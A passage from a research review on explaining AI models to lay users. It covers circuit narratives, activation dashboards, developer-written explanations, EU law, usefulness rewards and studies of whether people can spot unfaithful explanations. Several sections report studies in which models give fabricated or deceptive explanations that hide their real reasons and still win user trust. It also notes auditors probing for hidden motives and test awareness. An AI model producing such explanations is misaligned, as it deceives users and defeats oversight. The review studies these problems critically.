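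These rates suggest that the narrator usually reports the charts correctly and does better than many of the models that Sun and colleagues asked to discuss a list of phrase pairs. But the checker accepts some claims on very weak evidence. According to one published narrative, the word "of" helped the model connect "capital" to "France" and answer "Paris". The checker marked this claim as verified because the word's average score was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. The score shows that "of" had some influence, but not that it helped the model make this connection. The word also appears in the narrative as "Gof", which would puzzle most lay readers, because it includes a symbol that the software uses to mark a space.

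A circuit narrative contains the claim "The high activation levels suggest a strong confidence in the model's output." The checker approved this because it fit the general principle that late layers combine information into the final output. That principle isn't about confidence, and the checker didn't look up the probability of the answer. Several other claims in the narrative passed because they agreed with general beliefs about what early, middle or late layers do. A false description of this model could pass in the same way.

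An explanation can lose faithfulness in its wording or in the circuits it describes, and the checker covers only the wording. A separate experiment gives some support for the circuits. When Eidt and Feldhus disabled the features and connections that ELIA had identified, the model's output probabilities changed much more than when they disabled random ones.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its analyses. Students who were new to language models got 95% right on average, those with some experience got 98%, and experts got 100%. They found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that ELIA reduced the barriers to understanding.

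The study can't support that conclusion. On average, the novices missed fewer than one question in two attempts at the nine-question test. The test was so easy that it left almost no room for differences to appear, which is called a ceiling effect. The correlation was 0.30, but with 18 people it needed to be about 0.47 to be statistically significant.

Also, no group saw the charts without the narratives, so the students might have done just as well with the charts alone. They often relied on the person running the session for context, which a user at home couldn't do. Even the students new to language models were studying computer science, so they weren't lay users. They still found the attribution heatmap confusing, and the main circuit graph overwhelmed many of them.

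### Showing users what a chatbot infers about them

Other systems use a second language model to translate activations into sentences, without a chart in between. This approach is related to training models to describe their own computations. Huang, Yeh and colleagues write in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) that the main users of these systems are expert auditors, who look for things such as hidden motives or signs that a model knows it is being tested. They also warn that the second model may invent descriptions that the first model's calculations don't support.

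Huang and colleagues also classified eleven interfaces to models' internals and found only three designed for lay users, though their list omits PatchLens and ELIA. All three lay interfaces use visual displays. Each shows a few readings that matter to someone having a conversation, without a full explanation of the model's calculations.

The oldest of them, TalkTuner, shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot. The training data were conversations in which language models played users of each kind. A panel next to the chat shows the current guesses, which the user can change. Changing a guess alters the activations so that the chatbot answers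 as if the new guess were true.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers with scientific or technical backgrounds, took part in a test of TalkTuner. After six turns of conversation, TalkTuner's guesses about their age, gender and education were 78% accurate. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were 70.4% accurate for men and 58.6% for women.

The panel can be useful even when its guess about the user is wrong, because it can still accurately show what the model has inferred. One man saw that the chatbot took him for a woman, which explained why it kept recommending dresses.

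Because people could change the guesses, they could also run simple experiments without knowing anything about activations. Nearly half the participants found biased behaviour. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A woman got better answers after telling the system she was a man, which reduced her trust in it. The group was small and unusually well educated, but some participants used information about the model's internals to discover something they couldn't have learned from a single answer.

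Chen and colleagues used one set of classifiers to read the guesses and another to change them, because the second set worked better for making changes. A user who changes a guess and sees a different answer therefore hasn't directly confirmed the reading on the panel. In a separate test, however, altering the activations with the reading classifiers also changed the answers as expected for 80 to 93% of questions, depending on the attribute.

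### Showing users how a chatbot is likely to behave

The other two lay interfaces show a chatbot's own traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, the researchers found a direction in the activations by subtracting averages, as with the sentiment direction described earlier. The software measures the activations along each direction just before the chatbot replies and displays the scores in a circular chart with a segment for each trait.

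In the earlier version, the chart showed predictions based on the instructions a user had written for a chatbot. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people recruited online to design a chatbot for emotional support, and showed the chart to about half of them. Those who saw it rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

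The people who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot, at 5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7. It's unclear whether this is a good result, because nothing suggests that their chatbots deserved more trust. The evidence that the chart increased trust is also weak, since the change in trust from before to after the conversation didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The newer version updates the chart after every message and points out the trait that has changed most. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested this version on 246 people recruited online. Everyone first chatted without a chart, then had a second conversation with no chart, a fixed chart or the updating one, assigned at random. Participants rated six traits before and after chatting for ten minutes, and the researchers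 measured how far these ratings were from the activation scores.

Both charts reduced the error by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.36), and the updating chart did better than the fixed one (d = −0.32). The charts also made people less overconfident about predicting the chatbot. This is the largest test of internal readings with lay users covered here, and unlike the ELIA study, it has a proper comparison group.

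However, the charts displayed the same scores that defined the right answer, so someone who ignored the conversation and copied the chart would have done very well. For the ratings before the chat, the chart was on the screen next to the form. The study shows that lay users can read such a chart and use its information, which isn't trivial, but it doesn't show that they understood the chatbot's behaviour any better.

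That depends on whether the scores are faithful. Karny and colleagues found that the scores closely tracked how strongly the model was instructed in writing to express each trait (R² of at least 0.90). In simulated conversations, the scores also moved in the expected direction when messages were designed to bring out a trait. But explicit instructions are an easy case, and the chart is supposed to reveal changes that users can't see in the text. A more convincing test would compare people's ratings with independent judgements of what the chatbot wrote and did. Without such a test, a chart that misrepresented the chatbot could mislead users and still appear to improve their accuracy.

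## How can an explanation be fitted to its reader?

Interpretability specialists designed PatchLens, ELIA and TalkTuner. In ordinary products, software developers often design the explanations, and they may never have written anything for a nurse or a loan applicant.

### Developers writing for nurses and patients

In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 124 graduate students on a course about building machine learning software. (The experiment first appeared as *Policy alone is probably not the solution*.) Of the students on the course, 63% had experience as data scientists and 51% as software engineers, through research, internships or jobs. The students spent about eight hours on the task, after roughly four hours of lectures and lab work on explanation methods.

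The product, imaginary but realistic, was a smartphone that photographs the back of the eye through a lens attachment and rates diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students received a trained model and real eye photographs. They built one web page about the device in general and another about a single diagnosis, decided who the pages were for, and argued that the pages complied with a policy.

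The experimenters randomly assigned each student one of six versions of that policy. The short versions used a sentence from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for clear, plain-language documentation. The long versions added a list of requirements, such as evidence of accuracy, a description of possible misuse, and an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. At each length, one version gave the purpose as preserving people's dignity, one gave it as helping people and AI work together, and one gave no purpose.

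Almost all the students (98%) explained the diagnosis by marking parts of the eye photograph. Most used Anchors, a tool that looks for a part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the prediction the same. They had practised with it in the lab, so its popularity means little. Although 80% of the students named medical professionals as readers of the individual explanation and 45% named patients, many showed the marked photograph without explaining how to read it. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. On the general page, 79% gave a Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between the model's ratings and the correct ones, and 59% included a table of the model's errors.

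The researchers had expected a good page for a patient to cover only what the rating means, the chance that it is wrong, and what to do next. It might read, "The photograph shows signs of damage to your retina, rated 2 out of 4. This test can be wrong, so an eye doctor should examine you." This example leaves out how the model reached its rating, which may be what patients want, since people in earlier studies tended to ask whether a model was involved, what data it used, and who had checked it, and expected not to understand the technical details.

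The table shows how well the pages met eight of the nine requirements the researchers assessed. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences this large between the six groups if the policies made no difference.

| Requirement | Policy that included it | Pages that met it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system in general | Both | 64.5% | 0.4 |
| Name the organisation responsible | Both | Almost none | 0.08 |
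| Explain the individual result, at least to an expert | Both | 68% | 0.76 |
| Be clear and accessible to end users | Both | 2% | 0.97 |
| Give evidence of accuracy | Long | 82% | 0.6 |
| Describe limitations and misuse | Long | Few | 0.05 |
| Describe measures against them | Long | Few | 0.003 |
| Explain how to report misuse | Long | Few | 0.003 |

The 2% is the researchers' opinion of what nurses and patients would understand, as no nurses or patients rated the pages. The researchers had interviewed clinicians, regulators and people with diabetes, which they acknowledge may have made them stricter than ordinary readers. They also had a language model repeat the harder judgements, checked every disagreement, and changed 92 of 868 labels as a result. A panel of patients might have passed more than 2% of the pages, but probably not most of them.

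### Why more detailed guidance made little difference

Longer guidance helped when students could comply by adding a sentence, as with reporting misuse, though most still didn't add one. It made no difference to accuracy figures, which students reported whether or not their policy required them, because they had been trained to evaluate models.

Writing in plain language is a skill that a list of requirements doesn't teach. So few students succeeded that no comparison between the six groups could have shown a significant difference in accessibility. But nearly all of the 57 students who had an explicit eighth-grade reading rule in front of them failed to meet it, which is fairly strong evidence against relying on such rules. Some students also compared policies with each other, so the experiment may understate the longer version's effect on the other requirements.

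Many students didn't notice that they had failed. Of the 31 who claimed to show their pages were clear and accessible, the researchers agreed with two. Nobody offered a credible test, such as a readability score. One student called the language "very plain and accessible" because the page explained what a confusion matrix is. In their written reflections, almost all the students did describe plain writing as difficult, and one argued that engineers should spend their time on systems instead of documentation.

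Abba Omar and colleagues compare the students to inexperienced writers, who write down what they know without revising it for a reader. They also think the students failed to picture the setting. For example, some pages listed groups of patients for whom the model was less reliable but didn't warn the nurse to take extra care with them. Their proposed remedies include visiting clinics, assigning each student one reader, and testing drafts on a real user or at least a chatbot playing one. These are sensible, but the experiment didn't try them. Professional teams would have better access to doctors and patients than these students did.

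### Matching the explanation to the reader's role

More than half the students wrote a single individual explanation for two or more kinds of reader. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose that developers first decide who needs the explanation, then what to explain, and only then how to present it. They divide readers into four roles and suggest methods for each. Here they are with the eye-screening device as the example:

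| Role | Example | What the reader wants | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's engineer | To find and fix faults | Gradient-based scores, LIME and SHAP, tracing of internal circuits |
| Operator | The nurse | To make a decision with the model's help | Counterfactuals |
| Validator | A medical regulator | To check fairness, reliability and compliance | Gradient-based scores, LIME and SHAP, counterfactuals, probing |
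| Subject | The patient | To understand or contest the result | Counterfactuals |

(Probing means training a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations, as TalkTuner does.) By this scheme, the students mostly gave nurses and patients explanations suited to engineers and auditors.

Dhar and colleagues only propose the scheme, and they illustrate it with an imagined case. It would have prevented the worst mistakes in the experiment, but knowing a reader's role isn't enough to determine what they need. A counterfactual may help a loan applicant, but a patient can't act on "With fewer dark spots, your rating would have been 1."

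### What European law requires

Organisations sometimes have a legal duty to explain. Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people affected by certain decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system but often didn't build it. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one used for credit scoring or hiring. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

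The eye-screening device would probably fall outside this right, because the Act normally treats medical devices under a separate annex.

The explanation has to cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender might write, "A computer system scored your application, and a loan officer refused it mainly because of two missed payments." That describes the whole decision, including the loan officer's part, which a SHAP plot of the credit model would leave out. But the Article doesn't set a test for whether the missed payments really drove the score, and it doesn't define "clear and meaningful".

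The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. According to a Council of the EU working document written before the postponement became law, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, although Article 86 itself "may already apply". On that reading, the right is in force but covers no systems until December 2027.

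Even then, Article 86 may not cover many existing systems. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system on the market before that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86, but data protection law could still require one.

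Guidance on the new right has started to appear. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) wrote a manual for businesses on behalf of an Austrian ministry, with a section on answering requests. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends EU guidelines to make explanations meaningful and actionable, with links to enforcement and redress. The students' results suggest that enforcement may matter more than the guidelines. The students worked under a different policy and faced no penalty for failing to comply, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about the law.

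### Measuring whether an explanation helps

If developers can't easily write useful explanations, perhaps a language model can learn to. That requires a measure of usefulness that software can calculate many thousands of times. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for such a measure in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, starting with what people did.

A person answered a question, read a model's free-text explanation of its own answer, and answered again. Five people did this for each question, and the majority answer counted. The result put the explanation in one of three groups:

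| Group | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong |
| Unsure | Right | Right |

The second group mixes two problems, since an explanation that fails to help is less harmful than one that leads a person to abandon the right answer.

The questions came from two datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need a few facts and some reasoning, such as "Could Al Capone have read works from the Harlem Renaissance?" OBQA has multiple-choice science questions. The explanations came from an early version of GPT-3 and two sizes of T5, a much smaller model. On StrategyQA, about 18% of the explanations were useful and 35% were not, compared with 15% and 55% on OBQA.

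These figures understate how useful the explanations were, because no explanation could count as useful to people who already knew the answer. On StrategyQA, GPT-3's explanations were useful in 20% of cases and not useful in 26%, so at least 44% of the answers that started out wrong became right. But the questions have only two options, so a person who started out wrong and switched because they felt unsure would also be right. Some of these corrections may therefore have had little to do with the explanation.

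A useful explanation can also be false. People found one explanation useful even though it dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The movement flourished in the 1920s and Capone was born in 1899, but the wrong dates still supported the right answer, "yes".

Joshi and colleagues then checked whether cheaper measures could replace human participants. The correctness of the model's answer was almost no help in identifying useful explanations. For StrategyQA, it scored 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (complete certainty). T5-Large had the most correct answers and the fewest useful explanations. Similarity to a human-written explanation was little better, scoring 0.041 on a different scale. Some qualities that people could rate, such as being concise and adding new information, were related to usefulness, but software could not yet estimate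 them reliably.

People's answers to similar questions were a better guide to whether an explanation was useful. One explanation in StrategyQA says that the Moscow Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85, to show that the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. A person who has learned something from it should also be able to answer "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disneyland?" The researchers used GPT-3 to generate about six such questions for each original one and had people check them. Some reworded the original, some reversed its answer, and others needed similar reasoning about something else. Useful explanations improved people's answers to the new questions, while those in the "not useful" group often made the answers worse.

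### Training with GEN-U

The GEN-U score replaces the people with two small language models. One answers the new questions without the explanation and the other answers them with it. Each new question gets a score:

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the explanation and right with it
- 0 if it is right both times
- −1 if it is wrong with the explanation

GEN-U is the most common of these scores. For the Kremlin explanation, the results might be as follows (the answers are invented):

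| New question | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Kremlin bigger than Disneyland? | Yes (wrong) | No (right) | 1 |
| Does Disneyland cover more land than the Kremlin? | No (wrong) | Yes (right) | 1 |
| Is Disneyland smaller than the Kremlin? | No (right) | No (right) | 0 |
| Could Disneyland fit inside the Kremlin? | No (right) | Yes (wrong) | −1 |

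The most common score is 1, so GEN-U is 1. GEN-U scored 0.227 on the scale where the model's own correctness scored 0.035, which is a clear improvement but leaves most of the uncertainty about what helps people.

Joshi and colleagues used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-Large on StrategyQA. The training method, Quark, labels a model's outputs by how much reward they earned and teaches the model to produce the kind with the highest label. People then judged the new explanations in the same way as before:

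| | T5-Large | T5-Large trained with GEN-U | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers correct | 67.0% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Explanations useful | 15.1% | 17.0% | 20.3% |
| Explanations not useful | 44.1% | 40.2% | 25.8% |
| Unsure | 40.8% | 42.8% | 53.9% |

All three groups moved slightly in the right direction. The test set has roughly 460 questions, so two percentage points amount to about nine more useful explanations, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Chance could also explain the four-point drop in explanations that were not useful. The experiment shows that usefulness can serve as a training target without much loss of accuracy, but not that the training made explanations noticeably more useful.

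GEN-U also doesn't measure faithfulness. Its formula leaves out the model's own answer, so a model could answer "no", write an explanation that leads readers to "yes", and earn the full reward if "yes" is correct. For example, the explanation "the praise for the ending outweighs the complaint" would help a reader judge other reviews correctly, so a score like GEN-U would reward it even if it came from the faulty classifier that relies on "ending".

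This is the main difference from simulatability, where the observer has to predict what the model will answer, right or wrong. A tutor needs explanations that lead to the truth, while someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know how it behaves, including where it goes wrong. A developer who wants both could add a faithfulness reward, such as the one Cheah and colleagues used, but would then have to check whether the two rewards conflict.

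### Explanations for different levels of education

An explanation that helps one reader may be too hard or too obvious for another. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can adjust their explanations when told the reader's level of education. Its benchmark has 13,392 questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?", which GPT-4 wrote and people helped to filter. The models had to answer for readers whose education ended with elementary school, high school or graduate school.

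These answers explain the world rather than a model's decision, so the question of faithfulness to a model doesn't arise. They test only whether a language model can adapt an explanation to its reader. Any system that turns scores into sentences for the public would also have to do this.

In the first study, people acting as teachers read GPT-4's answers to 400 questions and judged which level each answer suited, without knowing the intended level. About 50% of their judgements matched the intended level, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Most of GPT-4's answers seemed right for high school, whatever level the prompt specified. The researchers had also collected answers to 40 of the questions from the web, and 79% of those matched.

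The comparison somewhat favours the collected answers. The researchers took graduate-level answers from journals and research papers, and elementary ones from the online forum Explain Like I'm Five, so style alone would often reveal the level. They instructed GPT-4 to leave out ornamental words, because it tended to mention playgrounds and other children in its elementary answers. These details would have helped people guess the level without making the answers easier to understand.

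In the second study, adults at each level of education read an answer and reported whether it contained a new idea and, if so, whether the idea connected with something they already knew. If nothing was new, they got a harder version, and if the new idea didn't connect, they got an easier one. Answers collected from the web were about 20% more likely, in relative terms, to meet both criteria than GPT-4's. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, who found the answer written for their level informative on only 19% of the questions. It did much better with people who had only elementary schooling. This is fairly good news for end-user explanations, since most readers are not specialists. But participants only reported whether an answer was informative, and the study didn't test what they had learned.

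### What readability scores can and can't show

A developer who can't run a user study can calculate a readability score. The Flesch Reading Ease formula, one of several that Joshi and colleagues applied, uses only the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. By the usual interpretation, 50 to 60 suits the last years of high school and 30 to 50 suits college. These are the average scores for answers at each level:

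| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

On average, three of the four models Joshi and colleagues tested clearly adjusted their answers to the reader's level. Llama and Qwen adjusted more than GPT-4, although they are small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The paper concludes that the levels are hard to tell apart, because individual scores vary widely and most fall between high school and college, but that is true only of the fourth model, DeepSeek.

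The grade labels can also be unreliable. "The label is positive because the reviewer loved the ending" has ten words and 17 syllables, so it scores 52.9. That score is usually interpreted as suited to the last years of high school, although most ten-year-olds could read the sentence. The formula can flag a page full of long words, and it would have helped the students with the eye-screening device. But it doesn't measure whether a reader will understand "confusion matrix" or whether an explanation is true, and the sentence about the ending is false for the faulty classifier.

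Both human studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Current models follow instructions far better, so the 50% is not a reliable estimate of what they can do. The three smaller models are newer than GPT-4, but Joshi and colleagues tested them only with automatic measures.

### Does simplifying make an explanation less faithful?

One of the students in the eye-screening experiment reasonably worried that oversimplifying "can lead to a loss of critical information". For example, the original film review classifier relies mostly on "wonderful" but counts "dull" slightly against a positive label. The explanation "The label is positive because of the word 'wonderful'" is true but omits the effect of "dull". "The computer liked the ending" is even simpler, but it wrongly implies that the classifier has an opinion.

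Leaving details out of an explanation is often acceptable, since every explanation does it and a patient has no use for most of them. Adding a friendly comparison is riskier because it adds something false. One of the few understandable pages in the student experiment compared the model to "a helpful friend who sorts out pictures". A patient would understand that at once, but might also expect the model to notice when a photograph looks odd and mention it, as a friend would.

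None of these studies measured what is lost when a technical explanation is put into plain language. Abba Omar and colleagues judged whether readers could understand the pages, and GEN-U measures only whether explanations lead to correct answers. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the Qwen models' short explanations helped observers more than their long reasoning did, which is a little indirect evidence that brevity doesn't make explanations less useful. But a short explanation can still be technical, and the experiment didn't compare a technical explanation with a plain version of the same one.

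Such a comparison would be simple to run with the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues used, which is the share of an observer's prediction errors that an explanation removes. Both versions would go to two kinds of observer, experts and lay readers. Suppose the results were these (the numbers are invented):

| Observer | Accuracy without an explanation | With the technical version | With the plain version |
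|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70% | 82% (gain 0.40) | 79% (gain 0.30) |
| Lay reader | 65% | 65% (gain 0) | 72% (gain 0.20) |

The experts understand both versions, so their drop from 0.40 to 0.30 estimates how much information about the model the plain version lost. The simplification raised the lay readers' gain from 0 to 0.20, which would be worth the loss in this case because they could not use the missing information anyway. If their gain had been negative, the plain version would have been misleading them, however easy it was to read.

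## Can lay users tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

A developer can publish explanations of mixed quality and leave users to ignore the bad ones only if users can spot which are unfaithful. Otherwise, someone has to check faithfulness before an explanation reaches them. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident, and Sun points out that they can hide faults like the film review classifier's reliance on "ending".

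### Showing people a faithfulness score

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to approve. For each classifier, participants saw an image, a highlighted area and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, then rated the classifier from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend).

For this score, an explanation is a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image. The score is the share of slightly altered versions of that image for which the simple model and the classifier give the same or a similar output. In this experiment, though, the classifiers didn't exist. The researchers drew the highlights by hand, half of them on the part of the image an expert would look at and half elsewhere, and gave each a very low score (such as 0.05) or a very high one (such as 0.95).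 They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate.

There were three tasks. For telling male from female monarch butterflies, the researchers taught only the students what to look for, which made the doctors the laypeople. For telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, they taught both groups. For telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, they taught nobody, so the doctors were the experts. The table shows how much a well-placed highlight or a high score raised average trust in the first and third tasks:

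| Task and group | Well-placed highlight, when the score was high | Well-placed highlight, when the score was low | High score, when the highlight was well placed | High score, when the highlight was badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex, doctors (lay) | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| Butterfly sex, students (taught) | +1.50 | +1.05 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| X-rays, students (lay) | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
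| X-rays, doctors (expert) | +1.81 | +1.11 | +0.82 | +0.11 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation agrees with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on whether it is faithful. The result for experts is clear. When both groups had learned to tell the two species apart, a well-placed highlight raised trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points, and a high score raised it by at most 0.30.

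The result for laypeople is much weaker. Only the +0.80 is statistically significant after correction for the study's 36 tests. Its p-value was 0.0008, which is below the corrected threshold of about 0.0014 (0.05 / 36), although the paper gives that threshold as 0.0001. The score had no clear effect on the students reading X-rays. The doctors responded to it more than the students did, at least when the highlight was well placed.

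The +0.80 score isn't reassuring either, because a faithful explanation can reveal a bad model. It meant that the classifier really did rely on the wrong part of the butterfly, yet the lay participants trusted that classifier more than one whose explanation revealed almost nothing.

The experts made a different mistake. A highlight with a score of 0.05 reveals very little about the classifier, so its position shouldn't affect their trust. But their trust still rose by 1.11 points when the highlight covered the right part of the lung. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which makes sense only if the highlight is faithful.

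Participants in this study saw the score on the screen, so they didn't have to detect unfaithfulness themselves. The "laypeople" were computer science students or doctors, and all had read an introduction to image classifiers and the score. Members of the public would probably find the score harder to use.

### Noticing highlights that make no sense

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), 286 participants judged whether tweets were offensive with help from one of three classifiers, the worst of which was trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. When given only the four highlighted words, the classifiers repeated their original labels for at least 97% of tweets if the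 words were the most influential ones, but for only 72 to 77% if they were random.

These are the average trust scores from a questionnaire:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights lowered trust in the middling classifier, so lay users sometimes react to a bad explanation. But four random words from a tweet usually look like nonsense, and people may have noticed only the nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether users would accept highlights that look meaningful but are unfaithful.

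What people did also differed from what they reported. When the 97% accurate classifier made a mistake, people who had first labelled the tweet correctly switched to the wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. These percentages are very rough because each group had about 30 people, with about one such mistake each.

Even obviously wrong explanations may not reduce users' trust in a model. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 crowdworkers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most of them saw a model's prediction, and some also saw a map of the areas that supposedly influenced it. The map came from the real model, from a model that had learned to use the background, or from a random generator that mostly marked areas away from the face. When participants rated how clear and reasonable the maps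 were, the real model's maps scored 5.37 out of 7, the background model's 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. The kind of map had no significant effect on how closely participants followed the predictions, although the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

Some participants did notice the problem. One wrote that the model was bad at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That was reasonable, because every group saw predictions from the same fairly good model. The comment also shows that a user can notice a bad explanation without distrusting the model.

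### An explanation that hides the real reason

Random highlights at least give the reader something to notice. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations that looked sensible and left out the features people would object to. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. Then they generated three sets of simple rules that imitated it, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations:

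| What the students saw | Predictions that matched the model's | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The students were paying attention, since they rejected the model almost every time they saw race and gender in the rules. The misleading rules gave them no sign that the model used either.

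Such rules can exist because features are correlated. If "ending" and "wonderful" always appeared together in film reviews, the rule "positive if the review contains *wonderful*" would predict every label of the faulty classifier, even though the classifier uses "ending". Checking the rule on ordinary reviews would never reveal that it is unfaithful. A tester would need reviews that contain only one of the two words, just as a tester of the bail model would need to change only a defendant's race.

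When six more law students could explore explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model. This result is promising, but it comes from a tiny group and depends on a tool that answers such questions faithfully.

### Explanations written by language models

Unfaithful explanations are even harder to detect when they are free text, because a language model rarely writes anything as odd as a random highlight. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who needed a headline. They rated suggestions, almost all from GPT-3.5, one at a time and then ranked some of them side by side for trustworthiness.

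To get unfaithful explanations, the researchers told the model to write a headline and then "a completely fake explanation" that differed from its actual logic. In another version, they gave it unrelated old headlines and told it to pretend that these had guided its choice. When people ranked the suggestions, they trusted ordinary explanations more than fake ones, and suggestions with any explanation more than those without. When they rated each suggestion separately, these differences disappeared, and average trust was close to 4 out of 5 whatever the explanation. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so the separate ratings better reflect everyday use.

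The rankings don't show that people can detect unfaithfulness, even when they have explanations to compare. Sharma and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the ordinary explanations were faithful. A model told to invent a reason may also invent a silly one, and people could have ranked the explanation lower for its silliness. The benefit of having an explanation is also uncertain, because the suggestion without one began with the claim that the model had reached its headline "after thinking deeply", and some participants said that this phrase made them trust it *less*.

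Later studies with language models mostly test explanations of wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) extend the work of Lakkaraju and Bastani to free text. More than 200 people reported nearly the same trust in persuasive explanations of wrong answers as in honest explanations of right ones. The most effective misleading explanations imitated experts, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which GPT-3 generated arguments that true news headlines were false and false ones true. These arguments were more convincing than honest ones. Both results are worrying, but neither is about faithfulness, since an explanation of a wrong answer can accurately describe the model's reasons for it.

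*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering this question by introducing errors into the reasoning itself. Each of 800 crowdworkers read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was acceptable, and said whether it contained an error. They reported one in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the unaltered texts, so the real detection rate for missing steps is lower than 39%. Their trust correlated mainly with whether they agreed with the model's verdict.

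Missing steps matter most here because unfaithful explanations typically leave out the real reason. The crowdworkers also had an easier job than an ordinary user. They knew to look for an error and could compare the text with the picture, whereas a user can't compare an explanation with the model's calculations.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took the step-by-step reasoning that two models wrote for simple mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model wrote it again. Then they showed 80 university graduates a sentence from the reasoning and four earlier sentences, and asked which of the four it depended on.

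Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific or technical background, frequent use of AI and more time per question made no significant difference. On questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

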